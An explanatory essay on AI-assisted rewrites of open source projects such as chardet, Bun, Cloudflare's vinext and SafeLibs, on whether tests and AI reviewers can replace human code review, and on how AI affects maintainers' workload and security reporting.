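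One quick release had become four, and Feldroy, a volunteer, had a new piece of software to maintain. The extra work came from uncertainty about the licence. Chardet's new code may never have run in binaryornot, and nothing in her account suggests it was faulty. She could have left the limit and the warning in place, but then binaryornot would have depended on a version that might get no more fixes. If Blanchard had published the rewrite as a separate package, binaryornot could have kept using the old chardet without a warning, and she could have looked into the new one when she had time.

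### Three ways to deliver a rewrite

Maintainers can publish a rewrite as an ordinary update (as Bun's team did), as a new major version under the old name (as Blanchard did), or as a new package.

| | Ordinary update | New major version | New package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User consent | Most users get the rewrite without choosing it | Projects with an upper limit can refuse, while others get it without choosing | Every project has to choose it |
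| Discoverability | Nobody has to look for it | Nobody has to look for it, and the number warns of a break | Users have to hear of it and change their lists of dependencies |
| Security fixes | Fast for users who accept updates | Fast for users who accept the rewrite, but others need separate fixes for the old version | Fast for users who move, but the old package needs separate fixes |

A new major version warns only people who check the version number. A project that depends on chardet only through another package does not set the version limit itself. A new package protects such projects better because the old code stays in place until someone upstream decides to replace it.

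A new package is also harder to find and easier to confuse with others. Another developer has used AI to rewrite chardet 7's detection engine in Rust and published it under a different package name. Its description, *chardet* on PyPI, repeats the words "same package name" from Blanchard's release note, next to a warning that this is an AI experiment and not an official replacement. A stranger could copy a description without adding such a warning. Users looking for a successor therefore need the maintainer to recommend one through the old package.

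A version of chardet has been released under a new name before. In December 2012 Ian Cordasco published one for Python 3 as a separate package called charade. Projects could try charade while others stayed on chardet. A year later Blanchard merged it back, so that a single package supported both Python 2 and Python 3.

Blanchard could have done the same with the rewrite, releasing it under a temporary name for a few months before it became chardet 7. Users who chose to try it would probably have been the first to find the changed encoding names and the confusion over Git identifiers. Companies would also have had time to get legal advice before the new code arrived in their products, although this would not have settled the licence dispute.

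Security fixes are the best argument for keeping the old name. If both versions share a dangerous fault, a maintainer who has split the project has to fix it and publish the fix twice, and one with little time may neglect the old package. But keeping the name does not help people who refuse the rewrite. After version 6's last release on February 22, chardet's changelog shows no releases for eight days, then six releases of version 7 by March 26, with no further fixes for version 6.

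For a port that keeps its licence, such as Bun's, a clearly marked major version and a year of security fixes for the old code would give users most of what a new name offers. The case for a new name is stronger for chardet, because users can test whether a new version still recognises their files but not whether its licence is valid.

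## The view that users should generate their own copies

When Audrey Feldroy took chardet out of binaryornot, she wrote a small replacement that did only what her package needed. Some programmers think more users should do this, now that agents write code so cheaply. A user can have an agent write a small replacement for a dependency, or keep a fork (a separate copy of the dependency's code) and have an agent fix or change it. Either way, the user no longer has to wait for a maintainer's fixes or receive rewrites they didn't ask for.

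### A freedom that few people used

Open source licences have always allowed users to change the programs they run. Willison argues in *My comment on Devtools must be open source* (2026) that even expert programmers could rarely justify the time, so in practice users relied on other people to make the changes. He thinks AI has changed this. Several times a day he asks Claude to download a project and explain how some part of it works. The trouble of compiling an unfamiliar program used to put him off, but now he gives the job to an agent and comes back ten minutes later. He does not yet habitually modify the software he uses.

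The essay *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* (2026) connects this view to Richard Stallman's idea of free software, which users may run, study, modify and share. It argues that online services made these freedoms seem theoretical, because most people never saw the source code of the software they depended on.

A commenter replying to Willison on the forum Hacker News returned to Stallman's example of a printer driver he wanted to fix. Software updates were rare then, so a user's repair could last for years. Programs now change constantly, and the commenter called it "a really big stretch" to expect users to maintain private forks indefinitely.

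Electrobun's developer and Prisma both decided against keeping private copies of Bun for this reason. An agent can do much of the work of merging a user's changes into each new release, but there is far more to merge when the original project also uses agents.

### What a private version protects against

If an application accepts updates automatically, anyone who can publish a new version of one of its dependencies can put code into it. A function in the user's own project changes only when someone on that project changes it. The user also has no package to install, so nobody can trick them into installing a malicious one with a similar name.

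Users can get much of this protection by specifying an exact version instead of writing a replacement, and they can still look up any security notice about that version. But a private replacement can also leave out every feature the user never calls, and it doesn't have to bring in other packages.

### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React, a library for web interfaces. Vercel, a hosting company, maintains it. Cloudflare, which also hosts websites, had been running its customers' Next.js applications using OpenNext, a tool that adapts the framework's finished output for other companies' servers. New versions of Next.js changed that output in unpredictable ways, and adapting to each change took a lot of work.

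In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, used Claude to write vinext, a replacement for Next.js that offers developers the same functions and settings. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, he puts the cost at about $1,100 in tokens, excluding his own time. Cloudflare had tried such a rebuild once before, without AI.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave agents one task at a time. An agent wrote the code and its tests, and Faulkner merged the change if the tests passed. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the review comments. Some changes were wrong, and he regularly had to redirect the work. Within a week, vinext covered 94% of what Next.js offers to developers.

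In a test, vinext built a 33-route application for release up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js and sent 57% less code to the browser. Much of the speed came from Vite, a build tool that other people had already written. With the older Vite 7, vinext was only 1.6 times as fast as Next.js. The comparison did not measure how quickly the finished site responds to visitors. *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* later reported that Next.js was faster when a server had to start an application from nothing.

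Cloudflare warned in its announcement that vinext was experimental and had not yet handled much traffic. A US government design team was already using it for a beta version of CIO.gov.

### What the tests left out

Security researchers examined vinext within days. Vercel's chief executive, rauchg, posted that the company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare for customers, and PentesterLab (2026) joked about "spite-auditing", but another company independently found some of the same faults.

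That company was Hacktron, which sells an AI agent that looks for security flaws. One of its researchers told the agent where to look and left it running while they slept. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the agent returned 45 findings. The researcher discarded false positives and some minor problems, then confirmed 24 by hand, four of them critical. Cloudflare has since fixed the faults.

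The most serious flaw could let one visitor's request pick up another visitor's login. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's information separate, but under some conditions vinext kept it all in one shared place. The tests missed this because they sent only one request at a time.

Another fault in vinext came from a missing rule about stored responses. To save work, a server can store a response and send it to the next person who makes the same request. Next.js does not share a stored response if the original request included login details, a rule its developers added after problems on real websites. The rule was in neither the documentation nor the tests, so vinext lacked it and could send one person's private data to someone else.

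Vinext also changed a default. Next.js lets developers write a single login check that protects every address on a site, including those that programs use to fetch data. In vinext, the check skipped those addresses unless the developer specified otherwise. Anyone who moved a site to vinext could therefore lose this protection without changing their own code.

Vinext's users lost old fixes, as Spolsky warned, although Faulkner's agents wrote it from scratch and so had no fixes to discard. A file-by-file translation like Bun's would probably have kept the caching rule, even though no test required it.

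Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, says in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that the agents also reproduced security flaws that Next.js had once had. When the team pointed the agents to the public list of those flaws, they found and fixed them immediately. Knecht thinks one extra instruction at the start would have made vinext much safer.

He is probably right, and anyone who generates a private version should give that instruction. But the list exists because many people used and attacked the same framework and published what they found. If most users had their own versions, they would rarely publish the flaws they found, and later agents would have less to learn from.

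Independent code can also avoid the original's faults. When researchers disclosed a new group of vulnerabilities in React and Next.js in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) stated that the latest version of vinext had none of them. Cloudflare had received the details shortly before the public did. The owner of a private version would normally get no early warning and would have to work out whether each announced flaw also existed in their own code.

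### From one week's work to version 1.0

An early description of vinext, preserved in a copy on GitHub, answers the question of who reviews the code with "Mostly nobody." It recommends that developers who want "the safer, more proven option" start with OpenNext. By September, according to Best of JS's *vinext*, people were reviewing every change before it was merged, though the tests were still the main safeguard.

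On September 28, Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced version 1.0 of vinext and called it ready for production. The first working version had taken less than a week, and version 1.0 came seven and a half months after work began. Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its servers.

The work continues because Next.js keeps changing. Faulkner's first comparison used version 16.1.6, and Vercel's *Next.js* site now lists 16.4.0 as the latest release. In March, the vinext team added an automatic process that watches for changes in early versions of Next.js, according to release notes on GitHub. The team also planned to follow every change to the Next.js code. A company that wants only the features its own website uses could ignore most of these changes but would still have to watch for security fixes.

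Vinext is strong evidence that rebuilding a large framework has become cheap, but weaker evidence for private versions, because Cloudflare published it. Outside contributors sent fixes, and Faulkner told Forrester that his team merged changes readily, knowing there were bugs, because it trusted the community to find solutions. Vercel and Hacktron could examine the code because it was public. If a company had generated the same framework for its own website, the login fault might have remained until a customer saw someone else's account.

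### Why public tests make copying easier

Faulkner gives four reasons why the rebuild worked:

- Next.js has thorough documentation, and years of public discussion of it are in the model's training data.
- Its public test suite contains thousands of tests.
- Vite already did the hardest parts of preparing a site.
- The models had recently become able to handle a codebase of this size.

The tests were especially useful because an agent can run them without help. Documentation might explain that a function redirects visitors who are not logged in, but someone still has to decide whether the new code does this. A test sends the request and checks the response, so an agent can read the error and try again for hours. Faulkner's team copied tests directly from Next.js, whose licence permits this.

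According to The Stack's *nice open source project you got there*, open projects give coding agents an enormous amount of material to work with. A project that publishes good tests is easier to replace, which is why the makers of tldraw half-jokingly suggested hiding theirs.

Hiding tests would harm the people who help a project more than the people who copy it. Contributors could not check their work before sending it, and Linux distributions could not test the versions they build. Users would also find it harder to judge a rewrite like Bun's. A determined copier could still run the original program and compare its output with the copy's, though copying would take longer and the copies would probably have more faults.

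Publishing more tests might work better for everyone except a maintainer who wants to prevent copies. If the Next.js tests had covered the caching rule, Faulkner's agents would have had to follow it. Such tests would also protect Next.js's own users if its developers rewrote that code.

### One flaw and 1,000 users

Suppose a library with 1,000 users has a security flaw, and each user has a 1% chance of noticing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. That person reports it, the maintainer fixes it once, and the 1,000 users install the update.

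Now suppose each user has a private version with the same flaw. On average, ten users notice it within the year and fix their own code. The other 990 remain exposed without knowing it, because the ten who found the flaw cannot tell who else has it.

Private versions can leave fewer people at risk than a shared library if agents write different code for different users. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 private versions have the flaw. After a year, about 198 still have it. If 400 users of the shared library never install the update, they all remain exposed, though they can at least learn about the problem.

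Which case is more realistic depends on how often agents make the same mistake. Knecht's account suggests they often do, at least when they copy well-known software. Hundreds of private versions could then share the same flaw, with no one able to warn all their users.

Private versions make an attacker's work harder. A flaw in a shared library gives an attacker 1,000 targets, and the published fix shows where to look. With private versions, an attacker has to find a way into each one, usually without seeing its code. But AI agents have made this work easier too.

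Owners could also have agents regularly search their private versions for flaws. If each search costs $50, checking 1,000 private versions costs $50,000, compared with $50 for one shared library. Hacktron, which sells such searches, argues that finding flaws takes far more computing than writing code, because the writer needs only one version that works while the attacker can search for any way to break it. If Hacktron is right, users could spend more on checking generated code than they save by generating it.

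Fixes are also harder to distribute. Security notices identify software by package name and version, and companies use tools that search their applications for matches. A function that an agent wrote has no package name or version, so these tools will not find it.

### What the shared project loses

Danjou writes in *Open Source After the Extraction* that he kept maintaining one of his projects because people used it, reported bugs and sent patches. If users generate their own tools instead, he expects that starting a project will still be enjoyable but maintaining one will be less so. The remaining users would then depend on a maintainer who gets fewer bug reports and has less reason to continue.

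A private repair can also deprive the project of a future maintainer, because an agent can fix the problem before the user has spoken to anyone. Users could still send the repair back, as many of de Icaza's users do, but repairs stay private when a project refuses AI-written code, as Godot refused his.

Nolan Lawson, who has written about the fate of small open source libraries, expects "a future where we prize instant answers over teaching and understanding" (quoted in *Open Source Now for Rich Peeps*, 2025). The loss of understanding seems smaller for a user who reads the few lines an agent has written than for one who generates a whole framework without reading it.

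### When a private version is the better choice

Some functions are so small and so stable that a user has little reason to depend on anyone else for them. This JavaScript function keeps a number between two limits:

```
function clamp(n, low, high) {
  return Math.min(Math.max(n, low), high);
}
```

A programmer can read this one line of code in a few seconds and test it in a few minutes. The rule it follows will not change next year. Installing a package instead would give a stranger a way to change the application.

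Size alone is not enough to decide which code users should generate themselves. A function that converts a time from one country to another can be short, but governments change their clock rules, and somebody has to keep the function up to date. Code that checks passwords or reads files from strangers needs people looking for flaws in it, even if it is only a page long. In such cases a shared package is usually safer, if someone still maintains it.

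Nobody maintains the packages that Nesbitt classed as dead, so their users lose little by forking them. A fork that changes only what is broken also keeps the old fixes, which a version written from scratch could lose. The fork stays under the original licence, but it is unclear whether a regenerated version would, because the dispute over chardet is unsettled.

Owners of private versions can recover some of what they give up by recording which package and version they started from. When someone announces a flaw in the original, the owners can have an agent check their own code for it. This takes little effort, but it works only if the original still has enough users for someone to find the flaw.

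## Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace human reading

In Bun's port, vinext and most private replacements, agents write the code and people read little of it. Supporters accept this if the program passes thorough tests and other agents have searched the code for faults. Critics want a person to read the code as well.

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, takes the supporters' side in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that people who review AI-written code soon approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval only appears to make it safer. He proposes that independent agents review the code and that people approve only a few kinds of change, such as high-risk ones and new designs. Replacing a whole program is surely high-risk, so by his rule a person should approve a port like Bun's. Sumner did approve it, but his approval doesn't show that he read the million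 lines.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why tests that had failed to catch Bun's faults in Zig should be enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop" in Rust. Kelley created Zig and so has an interest in the dispute, but the question is fair. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler rejects many memory faults before any test runs, so Sumner does not rely on tests alone. For faults the compiler cannot catch, a gap in Bun's tests is as dangerous in Rust as it was in Zig.

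### What it would take to read a million lines

The port added about 1,009,000 lines. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the time needed is:

1,009,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,523 hours, or 63 weeks of 40 hours

At 200 lines an hour, reading would take 5,045 hours, or 126 40-hour weeks. Both speeds are assumptions. A reviewer can skim a list of constants much faster, but might spend an hour on 20 lines in which two threads share memory.

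If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, reading the whole port at the faster rate would cost about $252,000, compared with about $165,000 for the AI work that produced it. Anthropic could afford to have ten people read it full time, and they would finish in a little over six weeks. A volunteer with five hours a week would need almost ten years.

Few handwritten rewrites were ever read in full by a second person. Imtiaz and Williams found that only 9% of the packages they studied had every update fully reviewed, and most of those updates were ordinary changes rather than rewrites. But programmers who write code by hand have at least thought about each line once. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner read a lot of the code, but nobody had thought about each line of the rest.

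Human reviewers also miss faults. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe two that their AI agents helped find in operating systems. One, in the Linux kernel's networking code, lasted from January 2022 to March 2026 despite several rounds of human review and constant random testing. It appeared only if someone changed the network settings at a precise moment while data was being sent.

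The other was in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the code should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the comparison on the next line was reversed, so the code reused the block when it was too small. Apple shipped the bug in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to spot for anyone who looks at that line and knows what to look for, but hard to find by random testing. This is a good argument for reading code, but the bug lasted two and a half years even though XNU's source is public.

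### What tests leave out

A test tries one case and compares the result with an expected answer. Here is a function for the date library that gets leap years wrong, with two tests:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

assert days_in_february(2023) == 28
assert days_in_february(2024) == 29
```

Both tests pass, but the function gives the wrong answer for 2100, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year. An agent that translates the function faithfully will copy the error, and the translation will pass the same tests. If someone had recorded the function's answer for 2100 as a test, a correct rewrite would fail that test.

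The opposite can happen too, when a rewrite loses something that the original got right, as vinext did with the rule about stored responses.

Most tests also imitate an honest user. An attacker may send data that no ordinary program would produce, or change a file while another program is using it. A programmer has to think of an attack before writing a test for it, and even a suite of 60,000 tests may contain very few that simulate attacks.

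Tests are weakest against someone who hides harmful code. Suppose a program behaves normally unless its input contains a secret 64-bit number, and it compares the number in scrambled form, so that a near miss looks the same as any other wrong guess. If 100 billion random tests each try a different one of the roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible numbers, the chance of hitting the secret is about 1 in 184 million. A reviewer who reads the code has a much better chance of spotting the problem, because a comparison with an unexplained number looks odd. That reviewer could be an AI, so the weakness of tests is not in itself a reason to prefer human reviewers.

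### Whether AI reviewers miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% of faults still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two reviewers from the same model family come close to this because they share their training data and design. Monperrus accepts that models from one family may miss the same faults, and suggests using several different models.

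*The Specification as Quality Gate* also argues that an AI reviewer given just the new code can only check it against itself. Bun's reviewing agents had the Zig version to compare with. Having an original makes a port easier to check than a fresh implementation, where the reviewer has to work out what the program should do from its documentation and tests.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap. The reviewers checked 30 pieces written by Claude, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. When Claude reviewed the work twice, about 52% of the distinct findings appeared in both reviews, compared with 37% to 46% when the two reviews came from different models. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found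 42.7%.

Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also found no significant benefit from having Claude review in a fresh session instead of the one where it did the writing. That casts some doubt on Sumner's decision to hide the writer's reasoning from the reviewing agents, though he also told them to assume the code was wrong. The evidence is limited because Song no longer had Claude's original output for the same-model reviews and had to discard one set of records as unreliable.

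AI review is easier to judge when code either works or doesn't. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each solution without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions repaired | Solutions broken |
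| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

Claude gained nothing overall from reviewing its own work, which fits the argument about shared blind spots, but GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, so review by a different model does not always improve the code. The reviewer's skill seems to matter more than whether it comes from another company. However, these results come from contest problems, whose solutions fit in a single file and have little in common with a large program full of old fixes.

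The 13 broken programs also show that false alarms can do damage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, a far better result than Song's, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

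At those rates, a reviewing agent would wrongly object to between 29 and 854 of Bun's 1,448 translated files. Sumner told reviewing agents to assume that every change was wrong, which probably raised the number. Each false alarm could lead another agent to break working code while trying to fix it. Bun's tests could catch some of the damage, a safeguard that Xiang and colleagues deliberately left out of their study.

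None of these experiments compared AI reviewers with people on a large rewrite. They support using a strong AI reviewer from a second company and giving it something to check the code against, such as the old program. They give no reason to treat five approvals from one model as five independent opinions.

### Old faults in 24 new libraries

The SafeLibs project tested whether agents bring back faults that people have already fixed. Over a few months, Bajaj and colleagues had agents rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, including libpng, which reads PNG images, and libgcrypt, which handles encryption. Programs can use the new libraries without changes. The researchers also told these agents about each library's past security faults, other than memory errors, and instructed them to avoid those faults.

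An agent then searched each new library once for the old vulnerabilities, using details of those vulnerabilities as a guide. On average, it reported that several had been reintroduced per library. Bajaj and colleagues still consider the new libraries more memory-safe than the C versions, but Rust's compiler cannot stop a programmer or an agent from repeating a logic error.

However, they give no totals and do not say how serious the faults were or how many a person confirmed. Elsewhere, their agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a program meant to demonstrate it. A second group of agents rejected about half, and the researchers still found many false alarms among the rest. If the same happened with SafeLibs, the true average could be much lower.

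It could also be higher, because the agent made only one search per library and concentrated on known faults. The experiment had no comparison group of libraries rewritten by people, so it cannot show whether agents reintroduce more old faults than programmers do.

The result weakens Dane Knecht's claim that one extra instruction about past security flaws would have made vinext much safer. The SafeLibs agents had such an instruction, and some of the old flaws apparently came back anyway. Checking the rewritten code for known flaws seems to help more than warning the agents beforehand. Maintainers could also turn every old flaw into a test, which would protect later versions.

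### A slower rewrite by people

Programmers had already run into the same problem without agents. Most Linux systems depend on the GNU coreutils, a set of small commands such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. Contributors to a project called uutils have spent years rewriting these commands in Rust, mostly by hand. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, made the new commands its default in version 25.10, released in October 2025.

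Within weeks, some computers running that version had stopped checking for software updates. Rainer-Harbach (2025), in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, traced the problem to the `date` command. A script used `date` to calculate the time since the last upgrade. With the new `date`, the result was always zero, so the script skipped the next upgrade as too early.

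The uutils developers had already fixed `date`, but the bug had stopped automatic updates, so the affected computers could not fetch the fix on their own. Klode (2025), in *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems*, told people to install it by hand. The bug affected desktops, servers and cloud systems, and it caused no crash or error that their owners would notice.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had meanwhile decided that its own security review was not enough. It hired the security firm Zellic, which examined uutils in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Zellic reported 113 issues, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Of these, 73 came from the first round, which covered the commands that matter most for security. Zellic rated seven of the 73 as critical and 11 as high-impact, according to its summary, quoted in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith,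 2026).

Many of the faults had nothing to do with memory. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists 44 that received official vulnerability numbers. The new `rm` correctly refused to delete the current directory if a user wrote `.`, but deleted everything in it if the user wrote `./`. It then printed "Invalid input", so the user might think nothing had been deleted.

Others involved a gap between two steps. The command `mkfifo` creates a named pipe, a special file that programs use to exchange data. The uutils version first created a pipe that other users might be able to open, then restricted access to whatever file had that name. In between, an attacker could replace the pipe with a link to a different file, and the second step would change that file's permissions instead. GNU's version sets the right permissions when it creates the pipe. Rust's compiler accepts either approach, and both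 would pass an ordinary test, because nobody replaces the pipe while the test runs.

Funk found three such faults still in an up-to-date copy of Ubuntu 26.04 on May 1, 2026. He works on the GNU version, and he says he may be overestimating the faults' practical effect. By then Ubuntu's developers had gone back to the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` for that release, which will get support for years. *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that the uutils developers later fixed the faults that had kept the Rust versions of these commands out of 26.04, and that Ubuntu 26.10 uses the Rust versions of all three.

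The uutils rewrite, done slowly by people, lost some of what the old code contained, as the SafeLibs rewrites apparently did, so it's hard to blame such losses on AI alone. The results don't show which method is safer, because professional auditors spent months on uutils while an agent searched each SafeLibs library once, and the programs do different jobs. Ubuntu's users were better protected than most because Canonical paid outsiders to look for faults and could keep the old commands where the new ones weren't ready.

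### How people review AI-written changes

Two October 2026 papers by the same researchers describe how reviewers say they handle AI-written changes. Both report on 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, apparently from a single survey. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked each practitioner the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

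| Reviewers who | Human-written change | AI-written change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Typically block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Often pause a review because it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

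Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change, and they relied less on the tests. This is close to what critics of Bun's port ask for. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in size, if the contributor had explained and checked it, and if someone would maintain the code later. Bun's port met the last condition better than most pull requests do, since its team was going to maintain it, but it was far too large to meet the first.

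People who answer surveys may describe how they think they ought to review. Many of the participants came from active open source projects, so they may also be more careful than average. Observations of real projects are less reassuring. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that other automated tools do much of the reviewing when there is any. When people took part, they often directed the agent and did not inspect its code independently. In a separate study of 278,790 review conversations, Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, a much smaller difference than the survey answers suggest.

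*Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes the most worrying experiment for anyone who relies on human reading, in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers proposed code changes labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label made no measurable difference to which changes the developers accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex.

If that holds for larger changes, reviewers are least reliable on a complete rewrite, where users most need them. When a maintainer announces that people have reviewed a million lines, those people may have only approved long files quickly. So Monperrus is right that human approval can give false assurance. But his remedy works only if AI reviewers do better on the same code, and the experiments with contest problems and planted errors are too small to establish that.

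### Checks that add independent evidence

People can read the riskiest parts of a rewrite without reading all of it. At a careful 200 lines an hour, one person could read Bun's roughly 27,000 `unsafe` lines, which the compiler cannot fully check, in 135 hours, or less than three and a half working weeks. It would take longer in practice because the reviewer would also need to read some of the surrounding code, but even three times as long would be practical for a company. The same person could also review the code that checks certificates and opens files from untrusted sources. This review would not have caught Bun's file name bug, which was in an ordinary constant.

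Random testing, or fuzzing, can find faults without a reviewer guessing where they are. A program generates millions of inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it catches wrong answers only if someone has also written a rule for telling them from right ones. Sumner suggests that the team fuzzed the Zig version diligently too, but Kelley writes that Bun's developers told him they were not fuzzing anything. If Kelley is right, some of the improvement that Sumner attributes to Rust may come from better testing.

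A rewrite has an advantage over a new program here, because the old version can supply the expected answers. Developers can give both versions the same input and look for any difference:

```
for data in many_inputs:
    if old_program(data) != new_program(data):
        save_for_a_person_to_check(data)
```

Running the original and the rewrite on the same random inputs can find changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to test. The uutils version of `comm`, a command that compares two files, altered any bytes that were not valid text, while GNU's version left them alone. A few random files would have exposed the difference. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes ongoing work at Intel on running such comparisons at scale for programs translated from C to Rust.

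Comparing the two versions cannot reveal a fault they share, such as the leap-year error, and would probably miss the gap in `mkfifo`, where both commands normally leave the same result. Comparison works better for a port, where almost every difference is suspicious, than for a fresh implementation that is meant to behave differently. Chardet 7, for example, identifies many files more accurately than version 6 did, so a person would have to decide which of its new answers were improvements and which were mistakes.

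A staged release adds evidence from real use. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs has about a 95% chance of appearing in 30,000 runs, and a few thousand volunteers can easily complete that many in a week. Bun's early builds and its use in Claude Code provided this evidence before the stable release, and Canonical shipped uutils in Ubuntu 25.10 partly to gather similar evidence before its long-term release.

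Someone still has to notice the fault and connect it with the rewrite. The computers that stopped looking for updates seemed to be working normally, so developers running a staged release should also measure things that users don't watch, such as how many machines have installed the latest fix. Testers also need to be able to return to a maintained version of the old program. Ubuntu's users can still replace the Rust commands with the GNU ones, but anyone who returned to the Zig version of Bun got a program that its developers had stopped fixing.

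## Whether AI lightens maintainers' work or adds to it

Open source maintainers, who are often unpaid, usually have to read the risky parts of a rewrite, investigate the differences that testing finds and fix what breaks after release. AI can do some of this work, but it also lets strangers send maintainers more code and more vulnerability reports than before.

### Burnout before and since coding agents

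Maintainers complained of burnout long before coding agents existed. Tidelift, which paid maintainers to look after their projects, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. About 60% were unpaid, and about 60% had quit a project or considered quitting. Maintainers with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer, and Tidelift's business depended on persuading companies that maintainers needed money.

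Earlier research cited by Vanderose links the risk of burnout to hostile exchanges and the constant work of maintenance. Many projects also lack the money to pay for help. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites figures from an article for the Association for Computing Machinery. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million. Most people who use open source pay nothing.

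In the most recent survey, the Linux Foundation questioned 234 contributors and maintainers. Zorz (2026) reported the results in October in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers' top worry about AI-assisted work was burnout, while on smaller projects it was code quality. Respondents from the large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, although these projects have more people to share the work.

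Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was "low quality or AI-generated", and close to one in three on large projects. That category includes good AI-written fixes as well as careless ones, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the queue is waste. The survey ranked respondents' worries but didn't count how many respondents were burnt out, so comparing it with Tidelift's figures can't show whether burnout has become more common.

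### From false security reports to real ones

A security report takes a maintainer more work than an ordinary bug report. Someone has to reproduce the fault, decide whether it is a security problem, and write a fix in private. The fix often has to work in older versions that Linux distributions still ship, and the distributions need it before attackers learn of the fault. If the report is wrong, the maintainer may find out only after a lot of checking.

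In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool curl, said that AI slop was overwhelming the project's vulnerability reporting. By April 2026 the slop reports had stopped, and Zorz quotes him saying that curl was getting more and more "really good security reports, almost all done with the help of AI". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, noticed the same change that spring.

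Zorz presents curl as evidence that the problem can ease. The reports did improve, but Stenberg also said that month that he was spending hours a day on them. A maintainer can simply close a false report, but a real one needs a fix, a test and a release. Users are safer when someone finds these faults, provided the maintainers can keep up.

### The release that broke people's backups

Andrew Tridgell, who helped create rsync and maintains it, could not keep up with the work on his own. People use rsync to copy files between computers, often for backups, because it sends only the parts that have changed. Tridgell has 40 years of experience as a software engineer. He is retired and wrote that he would "rather be out sailing than working on rsync security issues".

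As AI-generated reports arrived in large numbers, rsync's maintainer decided that the project needed broader tests, testing on more operating systems, a search for faults, and extra checks to limit the damage when another check fails. In a reply to critics quoted by OSnews, he said he used several AI tools because this was "a huge amount of work".

Some reports caused friction as well as work. In April 2026 the rsync team complained that someone had published an official vulnerability number, or CVE, without first telling the developers, and had exaggerated the fault's severity (rsync, 2026). The team did not say whether AI was involved.

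On May 20, the rsync project fixed six more CVEs (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.4.3 released*). Two concerned symbolic links, files that point to another location. Rsync can run as a daemon, a background program that accepts files from other computers, and its owner can confine it to one directory. The daemon checked that a path stayed inside that directory and then opened the file. As with `mkfifo` in uutils, an attacker who could write to the directory might swap in a link between the check and the opening, and rsync would read or overwrite a file somewhere else. Only daemons with a non-default setting, `use chroot = no`, were exposed.

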